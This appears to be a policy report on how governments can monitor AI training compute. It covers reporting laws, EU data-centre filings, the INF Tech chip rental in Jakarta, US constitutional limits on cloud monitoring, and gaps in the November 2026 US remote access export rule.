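| Malaysia, Strategic Trade Act | Exporters and shippers of advanced US AI chips | Type of chip | Trade ministry: application for a permit | Chips that stay in Malaysia, and all use of them |
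| Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand | Apparently nobody, under any general duty on training compute | None | None | Most compute, unless another law covers the site |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Some buyers of US chips, under the terms of export licences | Set in the licence | US authorities: as the licence requires | Compute outside those licences |
| EU, Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centre operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | European database: energy and water use | Chips, customers and workloads |
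| Norway, data centre registration | Data centre operators | None in FLOP | National register: basic details of capabilities and workloads | The same customer's compute in other countries |

All five AI laws at the top of the table bind the companies that develop models or offer AI services. None requires a compute provider to report a customer's training run. The two laws that bind data centre operators in general, the EU's energy directive and Norway's register, have no FLOP threshold. The American remote access rule of November 2026 applies to companies that rent out chips, but it is an export control and covers only some of their customers.

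A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no such requirement.

It makes sense to bind developers because they know what they are training and how much compute it takes, and they can describe the risks, which a company that only rents out chips cannot. But an authority that hears only from developers has no independent list to check them against. A company that wants to hide a model trained above the threshold can choose not to file, and these laws don't require its cloud provider to report having rented it, for example, 4,000 chips for three months.

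Reporting on AI compute in the Gulf depends heavily on American export licences. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, allowing each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Such conditions may produce better information than a general law would, but the reports go to the US government, so a Gulf regulator would need its own law or agreement to obtain them.

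### The American duty on cluster owners

The rescinded US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from both developers and owners of hardware under the Defense Production Act. Developers above the threshold had to describe their training activities, how they protected their models from theft and how the models had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

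The interim definition of a large cluster required a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at their sixteen-bit peak, but just under 40,000 are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A developer could therefore have carried out a reportable run on a cluster that its owner did not have to report, leaving the government without an owner's report to check against the developer's. The definition also did not specify a numerical precision. Counting eight-bit operations, which the H100 performs twice as fast, would have lowered the threshold to about 50,000 chips, still more than the run needed.

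President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the developers' reports and the only general federal duty to disclose large clusters. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reporting quarterly, but never finalized it. California and New York have since restored some of the reporting by developers, but not the reporting on clusters.

### How many operators report when the law requires it

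The best measured example of compliance comes from energy policy. Since 2024, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database. That much power can run about 390 H100s, which would need nearly two and a half years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the directive covers much smaller facilities than the AI Act could reveal.

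Most operators apparently did not file. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants prepared, shows that the database received reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) in the first round. Six member states contributed no usable data. The table shows the seven states with more than 100 estimated data centres.

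| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share | Reporting and above 500 kW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

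Germany supplied 44% of the filings. Without Germany, the EU's rate would be 25%. Ireland's 15% is more worrying for compute monitoring than Portugal's 5%, because Ireland is a hub for some hyperscalers.

The 35% figure is not a compliance rate, because both the numerator and the denominator include data centres that had no duty to report. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above 500 kilowatts. The consultants based the estimate of 2,199 partly on a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, and they could not tell how many of those sites were large enough to be covered. The rate would be 28% if all 2,199 were covered and 55% if only half were. The directory may also omit sites, which would lower the rate.

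Some of the filings also look wrong. Installed power averaged 17 megawatts per site, but the median was 1.3. If all 770 sites averaged 17 megawatts, they would total 13 gigawatts, more than the roughly 10 gigawatts that Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* gives for the whole EU. Reported energy use averaged 19.8 million kilowatt-hours a year per site, equivalent to a constant load of only 2.3 megawatts. A few operators probably entered the wrong units. The consultants suspected the same error in some of the other figures.

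More filings also don't necessarily mean more information. Uptime Institute (2025) found that in the Dutch data for the next round, 27% of facilities reported neither their total energy use nor that of their computing equipment. Those facilities had 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the rest. A regulator who only counted forms would have missed how much of the capacity lacked these energy figures.

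Several things may explain the low rate. Operators that failed to report faced no known consequences, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. National law was also unfinished in places. According to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, operators must report now under an EU regulation while Ireland is still writing the directive's own provisions into national law. Operators' worries about confidentiality also compromised the second round of reporting, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Operators would presumably worry more if they had to report their chips and customers.

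A draft EU rating scheme would turn the filings into public efficiency labels, the first due by 15 August 2027, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. The labels might improve reporting by giving operators of efficient sites a reason to file, but they would do little to persuade operators who want to keep their sites secret.

### One training run in four countries

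Suppose a data hall near Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, contains 8,000 H100s. An American cloud company operates it and rents all the chips for 90 days to a software firm in Germany owned by a holding company in China. If the firm trains a model for the full 90 days at 34% utilisation, the run uses 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below those in California and South Korea.

The data center is in Malaysia, so Malaysian customs records should show the chips arriving, and officials can inspect the site as far as Malaysian law allows. The permit in the table applies only to chips that leave the country or pass through it, and the cloud company has no general duty under Malaysian law to identify its customer. If officials asked, the local subsidiary could reply that the contract and billing records are in the United States. It might also cite data protection law before handing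 over the names of individual users.

The American government can go directly to the cloud company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can obtain data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. But law enforcement needs a warrant or similar order in a particular investigation, so it can't use the Act to collect monthly reports on every customer. BIS has separate authority under the remote access rule because the customer's parent is Chinese. But the cloud company may know only the German firm's name, in which case Washington can't learn through either power that there is a Chinese parent to ask about.

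Germany can identify that parent more easily because the firm has to file in the national company registers, and prosecutors or tax authorities can demand its books. The firm also has to notify the European Commission of the training run if it puts the model on the EU market, but it may never have to if it gives the model to its parent for use only in China.

EU law also restricts what other governments can obtain. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign order to hand over personal data has no automatic effect unless it rests on an international agreement such as a legal assistance treaty. Article 32 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. Neither article would normally stop the American company from disclosing a chip-hour total that it keeps in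 Virginia, because the total is not personal data and is not held in the EU.

China can question the holding company about the purpose of the run. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may also have effects abroad, so Chinese authorities might learn more from the German subsidiary than German authorities do. Foreign authorities would struggle to get an answer from the parent, because Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A German or American request for ownership records could wait indefinitely.

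Blocking laws are thus a bigger obstacle to identifying the run's owner than to measuring the run. The US government can obtain the American billing records that show how much compute was used, but facts about ownership become harder to get the closer an investigator comes to the parent company. The best time for the cloud company to ask about ownership is on the order form, before the rental starts, when it can still turn the customer away. After that, an authority may need help from three other governments to get the same information.

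### Whether developers move to avoid rules

Moving to a place with fewer reporting rules, as opponents of those rules often warn developers will do, would only avoid duties attached to the site, such as Norway's registration or the EU's energy reports. A developer that sells a model in the EU has to notify the Commission even if it trained the model in Johor. California's duties likewise depend on the developer and its model, regardless of where the chips are.

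An operator would save little by avoiding reporting requirements, compared with what it spends on electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so choosing a country where electricity is two cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves $17.5 million a year. Filing an annual form would probably cost far less. Some developers might value secrecy more than the savings on paperwork, especially if they expect a report to lead to an inspection or a refusal.

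Most of what is known about where data centres are built concerns physical and commercial limits. Mondaq's article on the EU's data centre plans lists slow permits and scarce energy, land and finance as the barriers to building in Europe. The EU has almost 3 gigawatts less data centre capacity than it needs today, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026), which also describes proposals in Norway for licensing and for auctions of grid access. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues gave commercial reasons why training chips are concentrated in America: the first large group of customers was there, a few big sites are cheaper than many small ones, and developers elsewhere could send their work to American regions with little loss of performance.

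Some operators move for both legal and physical reasons. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the power and land they used, and reopened applications in 2022. Many operators built across the border in Johor instead. Singapore's restriction pushed them there, but it was a response to scarce resources, so those buildings are not evidence that companies flee AI regulation.

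The better evidence that rules move compute comes from laws that deny access to chips. In the 2023 census, no cloud region in China offered an H100, which American export controls had kept out from the start. The remote access rule targets the practice of getting around such controls by renting the chips in other countries. Data laws can instead draw chips into a region. One expert in the census study expected hyperscalers to install training chips in Europe for customers whose data must stay there.

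Chinese companies can rent compute abroad without moving or building a data centre. A company can open an account in another country within days, while a large data centre takes years to plan and connect to the grid. Permits and construction figures would therefore be a poor guide to evasion. An authority would learn more by checking who is renting, and whether foreign customers' orders jump soon after a restriction takes effect in their home country.

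There is much less evidence on reporting duties alone. A fair test would compare places with similar power prices before and after one of them introduced a duty, and check whether operators began building just below the threshold. Richardson and colleagues' dataset could be a starting point, since it includes more than 1,000 quotations about why governments and companies built data centres and what went wrong. But they finished collecting it in 2024, before the developer duties in the EU, California and South Korea took effect.

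## Mapping compute by provider: large clouds, small clouds, resellers and private clusters

A government that knows how many AI chips are on its territory still has to find out who uses them. It depends on the companies that own, house and rent out the chips for this information, and these are often separate companies with separate records.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the five big American owners and Chinese companies held about 77% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The other 23%, equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s, belonged to small clouds, developers with their own chips, governments and other owners. That would be enough for some 120 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP if all the chips were running and well networked. Shares of cloud revenue would be a less accurate measure of who holds computing capacity, because that revenue includes storage, databases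 and web hosting.

No provider has a general duty to report a customer's training run, so the last column of the table gives the closest equivalent.

| Kind of provider | Who knows the user | Who can measure usage | Nearest duty in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscaler | The provider, as far as the account holder | The provider | US remote access rule, for some customers |
| Small cloud | The provider, as far as the account holder | The provider, with less detail if it rents out whole machines | The same rule |
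| Reseller | The reseller | The original provider for the total, perhaps the reseller for each customer | The same rule |
| Online marketplace | The marketplace | The marketplace and the chips' owner | The same rule, for whoever counts as renting out the chips |
| Landlord | The tenant, not the landlord | The tenant; the landlord reads the power meter | Site reports, in the EU and Norway |
| State computing centre | The centre | The centre | Whatever its ministry or funder asks |
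| Private cluster | The owner, who is the user | The owner | Developer laws, above their thresholds |

Hyperscalers have the most complete records, because one company usually owns the chips, runs the data centre and sends the bill. But good records don't make a rental reportable. In *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, Osawa and Holmes described Google and Microsoft offering Chinese customers the use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China when American rules forbade selling those customers the same chips. Many smaller clouds offered the same service.

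New small clouds can appear quickly. According to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*, Nvidia accepted RiCloud AI, a Californian company linked to a Shenzhen group, as a partner about ten weeks after its incorporation. Nvidia has not publicly explained what it checked. Nvidia's partner directory is therefore a good place to look for new clouds, but a listing is weak evidence that anyone has examined a cloud's owners or customers.

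Reselling splits customer identities and usage measurements between different companies. Suppose a firm rents 1,000 chips from a hyperscaler and rents them out to ten start-ups. The hyperscaler can measure the work on all 1,000 chips, but its records list only the reseller as a customer. The reseller knows who the ten start-ups are but may have no measurements of their usage. If one of the ten is also a reseller, no company in the chain has a full list of users.

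An online marketplace lets owners of spare chips rent them out to strangers by the hour. The marketplace takes the payment and keeps whatever identity details the customer gave, while the owner may see only that the machine is busy. The chips are spread across many sites with slow connections between them, so they suit fine-tuning or running a trained model better than a large training run.

Colocation companies supply space, power and cooling for other people's machines. They can identify their tenants but have no contract with the tenants' customers. KPMG's *Beyond capacity* (2026) lists operators in Indonesia, from DCI, with eight sites and 119 megawatts, down to companies with a single site. It gives no capacity figure for Biznet and Moratel, which together have 13 sites.

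Finding out who hosts a cloud company's hardware can take several steps. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a visit by reporters to the Jakarta address of the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The subsidiary was not on the building's tenant list. It was using the office of MettaDC, a data centre company, and renting space in a third company's facility on an industrial estate outside the city. Indonesian police had searched the subsidiary's premises earlier in the year at the FBI's request. According to an unnamed official, they found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no GPUs. The official alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China. Whether or not the allegation is true, a register of tenants would have shown a cloud company with space and racks,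 but would not have helped anyone find the chips.

State research centres tend to know their users well. Scientists apply for time on a public supercomputer by project, and the scheduling software logs each project's hours, so the centre has its users' names, their purposes and their total hours in one place. Military centres presumably keep similar logs, but a civilian regulator is unlikely to see them.

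A company that trains on its own chips has better measurements of its compute than any outsider could collect. Few outsiders have had a right to see those measurements since the United States dropped its reporting requirement for large clusters.

### The INF Tech rental

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced a compute rental through at least four companies. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health.

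ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*, a Russian account of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reports that Nvidia sold the Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. In mid-2024, Aivres agreed to sell 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 of the chips, for a total of 2,304. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Indosat bought the racks only after it had secured INF as a customer with help from Aivres.

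The racks were installed in October 2025, more than a year after the sale was agreed. ServerNews places them in a Jakarta data centre between a private school and a housing complex. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs by exploiting* also reports that a Jakarta company operates them, and Indosat says that INF has no physical access to the machines there. PC Gamer's report that they arrived in China is almost certainly mistaken. Indosat may itself rent the data centre space. The Jakarta Post's *Pioneer in Indonesia, Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024) reported a plan to put Nvidia machines in data centres run by BDx Indonesia, a joint venture in which Indosat has a stake, but that doesn't establish where INF's racks are.

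| Party | Part in the deal | What it knew or was well placed to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Sold the chips | Its direct customer, Aivres; it says it evaluates partners before they receive its products |
| Aivres | Built and sold the servers | The buyer and the intended user, having helped bring them together |
| Indosat | Owns the servers and rents them out | INF's identity, the price and the hours; it says every foreign customer goes through the same approval |
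| INF Tech | Uses the servers over a network | What it runs on them |

Every company that needed INF's name to do the deal therefore had it, but none was required to report it to an authority. A former Commerce Department official quoted by PC Gamer said a rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have let American officials examine the customers behind such purchases. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

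Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the American export controls in force at the time. ServerNews explains that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad as long as they didn't use it for military intelligence or weapons. INF says it does no military research.

In March 2023, the United States put Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, on its Entity List of companies that American suppliers may not freely sell to. The seller, Aivres, used to be called Inspur Systems, and court filings cited by IBTimes UK describe it as an indirect subsidiary of another company in the Inspur group. But Aivres was not on the list, so Nvidia could sell to it. American law forbids anyone to buy restricted products on behalf of a listed company, according to The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, which reprints a New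 York Times investigation. The published accounts of the INF deal don't show that Aivres did this. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business.

It is less clear what INF has done with the chips. The Journal's subheading, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), says only that the chips "are ready to help" a Shanghai group. ServerNews expects INF to train models for finance and pharmaceuticals, while Indosat says INF uses the machines to run AI products for Indonesia and Southeast Asia. An outsider cannot tell which account is right without usage records from Indosat or INF. The difference matters because the duties on AI developers depend on training.

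Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 2.5 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second. At 34% utilisation, all 2,304 together would perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold for a training run and well below California's. Their combined rated speed is about a quarter higher than that of LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer.

The deal was also a small part of Aivres's trade. The New York Times investigation found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips and related Nvidia equipment. At the price Indosat paid, about $43,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy some 69,000 chips, thirty times as many as INF rented. The recipients included Megaspeed and Aolani, another cloud that serves large Chinese technology companies. IBTimes UK cautions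 that the records don't establish any illegal transfer of chips to China.

Mapping this trade by billing address gives a different result from mapping it by customer headquarters. IBTimes UK reports that when Nvidia switched its revenue reporting from billing address to customer headquarters in November 2025, it attributed another $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to customers based in China.

The American government has since tightened its rules twice. Guidance of 31 May 2026 covers exports of the best chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad (The Jakarta Post, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, 2026). That guidance alone would not obviously have stopped the INF deal, because the buyer was Indonesian. The remote access rule of November 2026 covers the rental itself. A week after it took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its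 manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary (The Jakarta Post, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, 2026).

### What a provider can observe

Indosat's invoices can show how many chips INF had and for how long, but not what it trained, and INF could use encryption to hide that from Indosat. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) describes the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell. All three encrypt stored data and let customers keep the keys so that the provider can't read it. They also offer confidential computing, which protects data during use by processing it in an isolated part of the hardware. Amazon says that its staff can maintain such machines only through a limited set of commands,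 none of which can reach customer data.

These protections hide the content of the work. The provider still knows that a customer kept 2,304 chips busy for three months.

| Arrangement | What the provider loses | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer holds the keys to stored data | Stored training data and saved models | Hardware, hours, activity of the chips, power, traffic |
| Confidential computing | Data in use as well, and possibly some detailed readings from the server | Hardware, hours, power, volume of traffic |
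| Whole machine without the provider's software | Readings from inside the server, such as how busy its chips are | Hardware, hours, power at the rack, traffic through its own switches |
| Landlord housing a tenant's machines | Chip hours and the tenant's customers | Space, power, possibly traffic on the outside line |

A landlord can estimate training compute from metered electricity use, but has to know the chip model. A rack like INF's draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the 32 racks need just under 4 megawatts. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take them 59 days and use about 5.4 million kilowatt-hours. A landlord who thought the racks contained H100s would estimate the run at about half its actual size, because H100s do about half as much work per kilowatt-hour.

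Network traffic is easier to misread, because a training run may not begin with a large upload of data. The Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. A provider watching its internet connection would have missed that delivery. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025). Traffic between servers is harder to avoid, and encrypting it hides the content but not the volume. But a job that fits inside one 72-chip rack may send little through the provider's switches, because those chips exchange data over the rack's internal links.

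### What American law allows a provider to look at

Cloud companies also promise not to look at customers' content. Amazon's terms say it won't access this content without customers' consent and will disclose it only to comply with the law or a binding order. Microsoft denies its staff access by default, and says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's looser terms let it process data to provide, secure and monitor its services. Since such contracts allow for legal orders, a new reporting law could override most of these promises. Lu therefore asks what the US Constitution would allow such a law to require.

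The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a private company that searches its customers' files unless the company is acting as the government's agent. The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company is acting as an agent. Some lower courts ask whether the government knew of the search and acquiesced, and whether the company meant to help the authorities or serve its own ends. Others look at whether the government compelled the search.

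The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan files and then reported a match. In *United States v. Bebris*, another appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

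Lu infers that a cloud company could report a training run it already knew about without becoming a government agent. The company would find it harder to argue that it wasn't a government agent if a law made it open customers' training data to judge what a model was for. Cloud companies aren't known to do this now, so they would struggle to claim that they were doing it for their own reasons. Appeals courts also disagree on whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed, so officials might need one to examine data from a suspicious training run flagged only by software.

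Usage records have much less protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this in 1979 to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. Lu treats chips ordered, usage logs and payment details as the same kind of record. She expects encrypted content to stay protected, partly because the Court refused in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) to treat mobile phone location data as truly volunteered. Courts are split on whether accepting a provider's terms of service waives a customer's protection. Lu doubts the three companies' current terms would be enough, since none says the provider will monitor content for the police.

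She also sees a First Amendment problem in forcing a provider to write decryption software. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and the government generally may not compel speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before a court settled the question. A requirement to report facts about compute would probably survive a challenge. A draft federal rule from January 2024 went further and would require cloud companies to report when foreign customers train models that could help in cyberattacks. It didn't explain how a provider should judge whether a model could do this.

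Lu concludes that governments should ask for objective facts, such as who the customer is, how much compute it used and for how long, but should not look at customers' data. She accepts that limiting what regulators receive may make the scheme less useful.

Orin Kerr, a legal scholar whose work Lu discusses, disputed one of her premises in 2001. He argued that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu answers that people can learn a foreign language, but they can't read encrypted text without the key. Later Supreme Court decisions about phones also favour her position.

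Foreign customers pose a harder problem for her argument. The draft rule she criticises applied only to them, and in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant. A Shanghai company renting chips in Jakarta could hardly expect more protection. It is less clear whether the company would be protected if its data were on a server in Virginia.

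Lu may also be too confident about usage records. A monthly total of chip hours resembles a phone bill, but second-by-second readings of power and memory can help a classifier identify the kind of job running. A court might see those readings as closer to the location histories in *Carpenter*. The monthly total and the customer's name are usually enough to find coverage gaps, and Lu's case for disclosure is strongest for those records.

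### Exempting small providers

Lu suggests limiting which companies a monitoring law covers, as well as what it requires of them. Small providers have a fair case for relief because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a compliance officer costs $100,000 a year and a provider earns $3 per chip-hour with every chip rented around the clock. That cost would be 6% of revenue for a provider with 64 chips, but less than 0.2% for one with 2,304.

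How much capacity goes unmonitored when small providers are exempt depends on how chips are distributed among firms. In a hypothetical country, one cloud has 50,000 H100s, ten have 2,000 each and 300 have 100 each. Exempting firms with fewer than 1,000 chips removes 300 of the 311 firms from monitoring, along with 30% of the capacity. None of the exempt firms could host more than about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training in 90 days, although a customer could exceed that by renting from many of them at once. Raising the cut-off to 5,000 chips exempts only ten more firms but leaves half the capacity unmonitored. Each of those ten could host a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the same period.

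A revenue cut-off is easier to administer because companies already keep accounts, but it can exempt very large clusters. If a law on clouds used the $500 million revenue limit from California's law on AI developers, a provider charging $3 an hour per chip could rent out 19,000 Blackwell chips year-round and remain exempt. Those chips could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than the compute threshold in the same California law. At $2 an hour, the provider could rent out 28,500 chips and still be exempt.

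Revenue also includes income unrelated to AI. A telecoms company with a single rack could exceed the limit through its phone business, while a new cloud with a full data hall might fall below it because it has not completed its first financial year. A cut-off based on capacity avoids both problems if it measures the combined speed of the chips and counts all companies under the same owner together. Otherwise an owner could stay below the cut-off by splitting 18,000 chips among twenty companies with 900 each.

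The date of the test matters too, because providers can grow fast. INF's racks at Indosat need less than 4 megawatts. In August 2026, Indosat launched a venture called Zankore that plans about 200 megawatts of AI capacity in the first half of 2027 and eventually a gigawatt, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). The reported halt in Nvidia shipments may delay that expansion. If a law required capacity tests only once a year, a provider could grow fiftyfold between tests and stay exempt for months. The duty should therefore begin when the chips that take the provider over the limit are installed.

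## Checking one rule for gaps: the United States rule of November 2026 on remote access

The remote access rule is the closest thing in force to a worldwide duty on companies that rent out advanced chips, so any gap in it could leave a lot of compute uncovered. One way to look for gaps is to take each condition that triggers the rule and ask how someone could arrange a rental to avoid meeting it, and who would notice.

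### Renting what Chinese companies could not buy

For years BIS treated cloud computing as outside its regulations. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS likewise held that a foreigner who used a program on an American server had not received an export, as long as they could not download the program or obtain its code.

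In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company took delivery (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence. But the rule did not expressly address whether the subsidiary could rent them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. The article attributes this mainly to data centres serving Chinese customers and says some smuggling probably contributed too.

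The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. It would also have controlled the export of some models' weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

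BIS also issued a policy statement on cloud services, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The statement treated training a model for a Chinese company, in any data centre worldwide, as a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence use. A supplier had to investigate, but could go ahead if it found nothing wrong.

INF Tech's use of 2,304 chips in Jakarta is one example of what remained possible. The American government has also alleged that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used servers in Thailand for its Kimi K3 model. Even if the allegation is true, whether anyone broke the law would depend on who bought the servers and on what terms Moonshot used them.

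The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and replaces it with narrower controls. This weakens monitoring, because a worldwide licence requirement would have given BIS a record of large chip shipments to most countries, including many that have no connection with China.

### What triggers a licence

The new rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence to export listed chips or servers, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban on renting computing power to these companies.

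TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At eight bits it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. National Law Review works out how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

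| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the B200's rating, INF Tech's chips add up to about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 7,800 H100s, not counting cooling. The new threshold is about a tenth of those H100s' combined TPP.

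The threshold applies to the total access that companies from restricted countries receive at a data centre. If a hundred Chinese start-ups each rent eight H100s at the same data centre, their 800 chips together exceed the threshold, even though each company is far below it. But one Chinese company could rent 1,400 H100s, 700 from each of two unrelated providers, without either provider exceeding the threshold.

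**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two of its own halls if the halls work together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

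**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** A subsidiary in Frankfurt counts as Chinese if the company at the top of its ownership chain is headquartered in Shanghai. The wording is harder to apply to a company with no single parent. Suppose a Shenzhen company spins off its AI laboratory as an independent firm headquartered in Singapore and keeps 30% of the shares. The new firm arguably has no ultimate parent in China.

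BIS anticipated this kind of restructuring. In its notes on the rule, it tells suppliers to find out whether a restricted country's companies or residents directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as extending "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If that interpretation is wrong, the supplier must still ask about the 30% stake but might not need a licence because of it.

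**Indirect access.** The rule also covers compute provided "for" a Chinese company through somebody else. According to Holland & Knight, this includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train a model for a Chinese company, or that provides models to such a company. The last case is so broad that it might include a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its model in China. The Norwegian data centre would need to know who the developer's customers are, which few landlords or cloud companies ask.

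**Knowledge.** Under the export regulations, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is the rule's most useful feature for monitoring, because a data centre that refuses to answer may find it hard to buy more chips.

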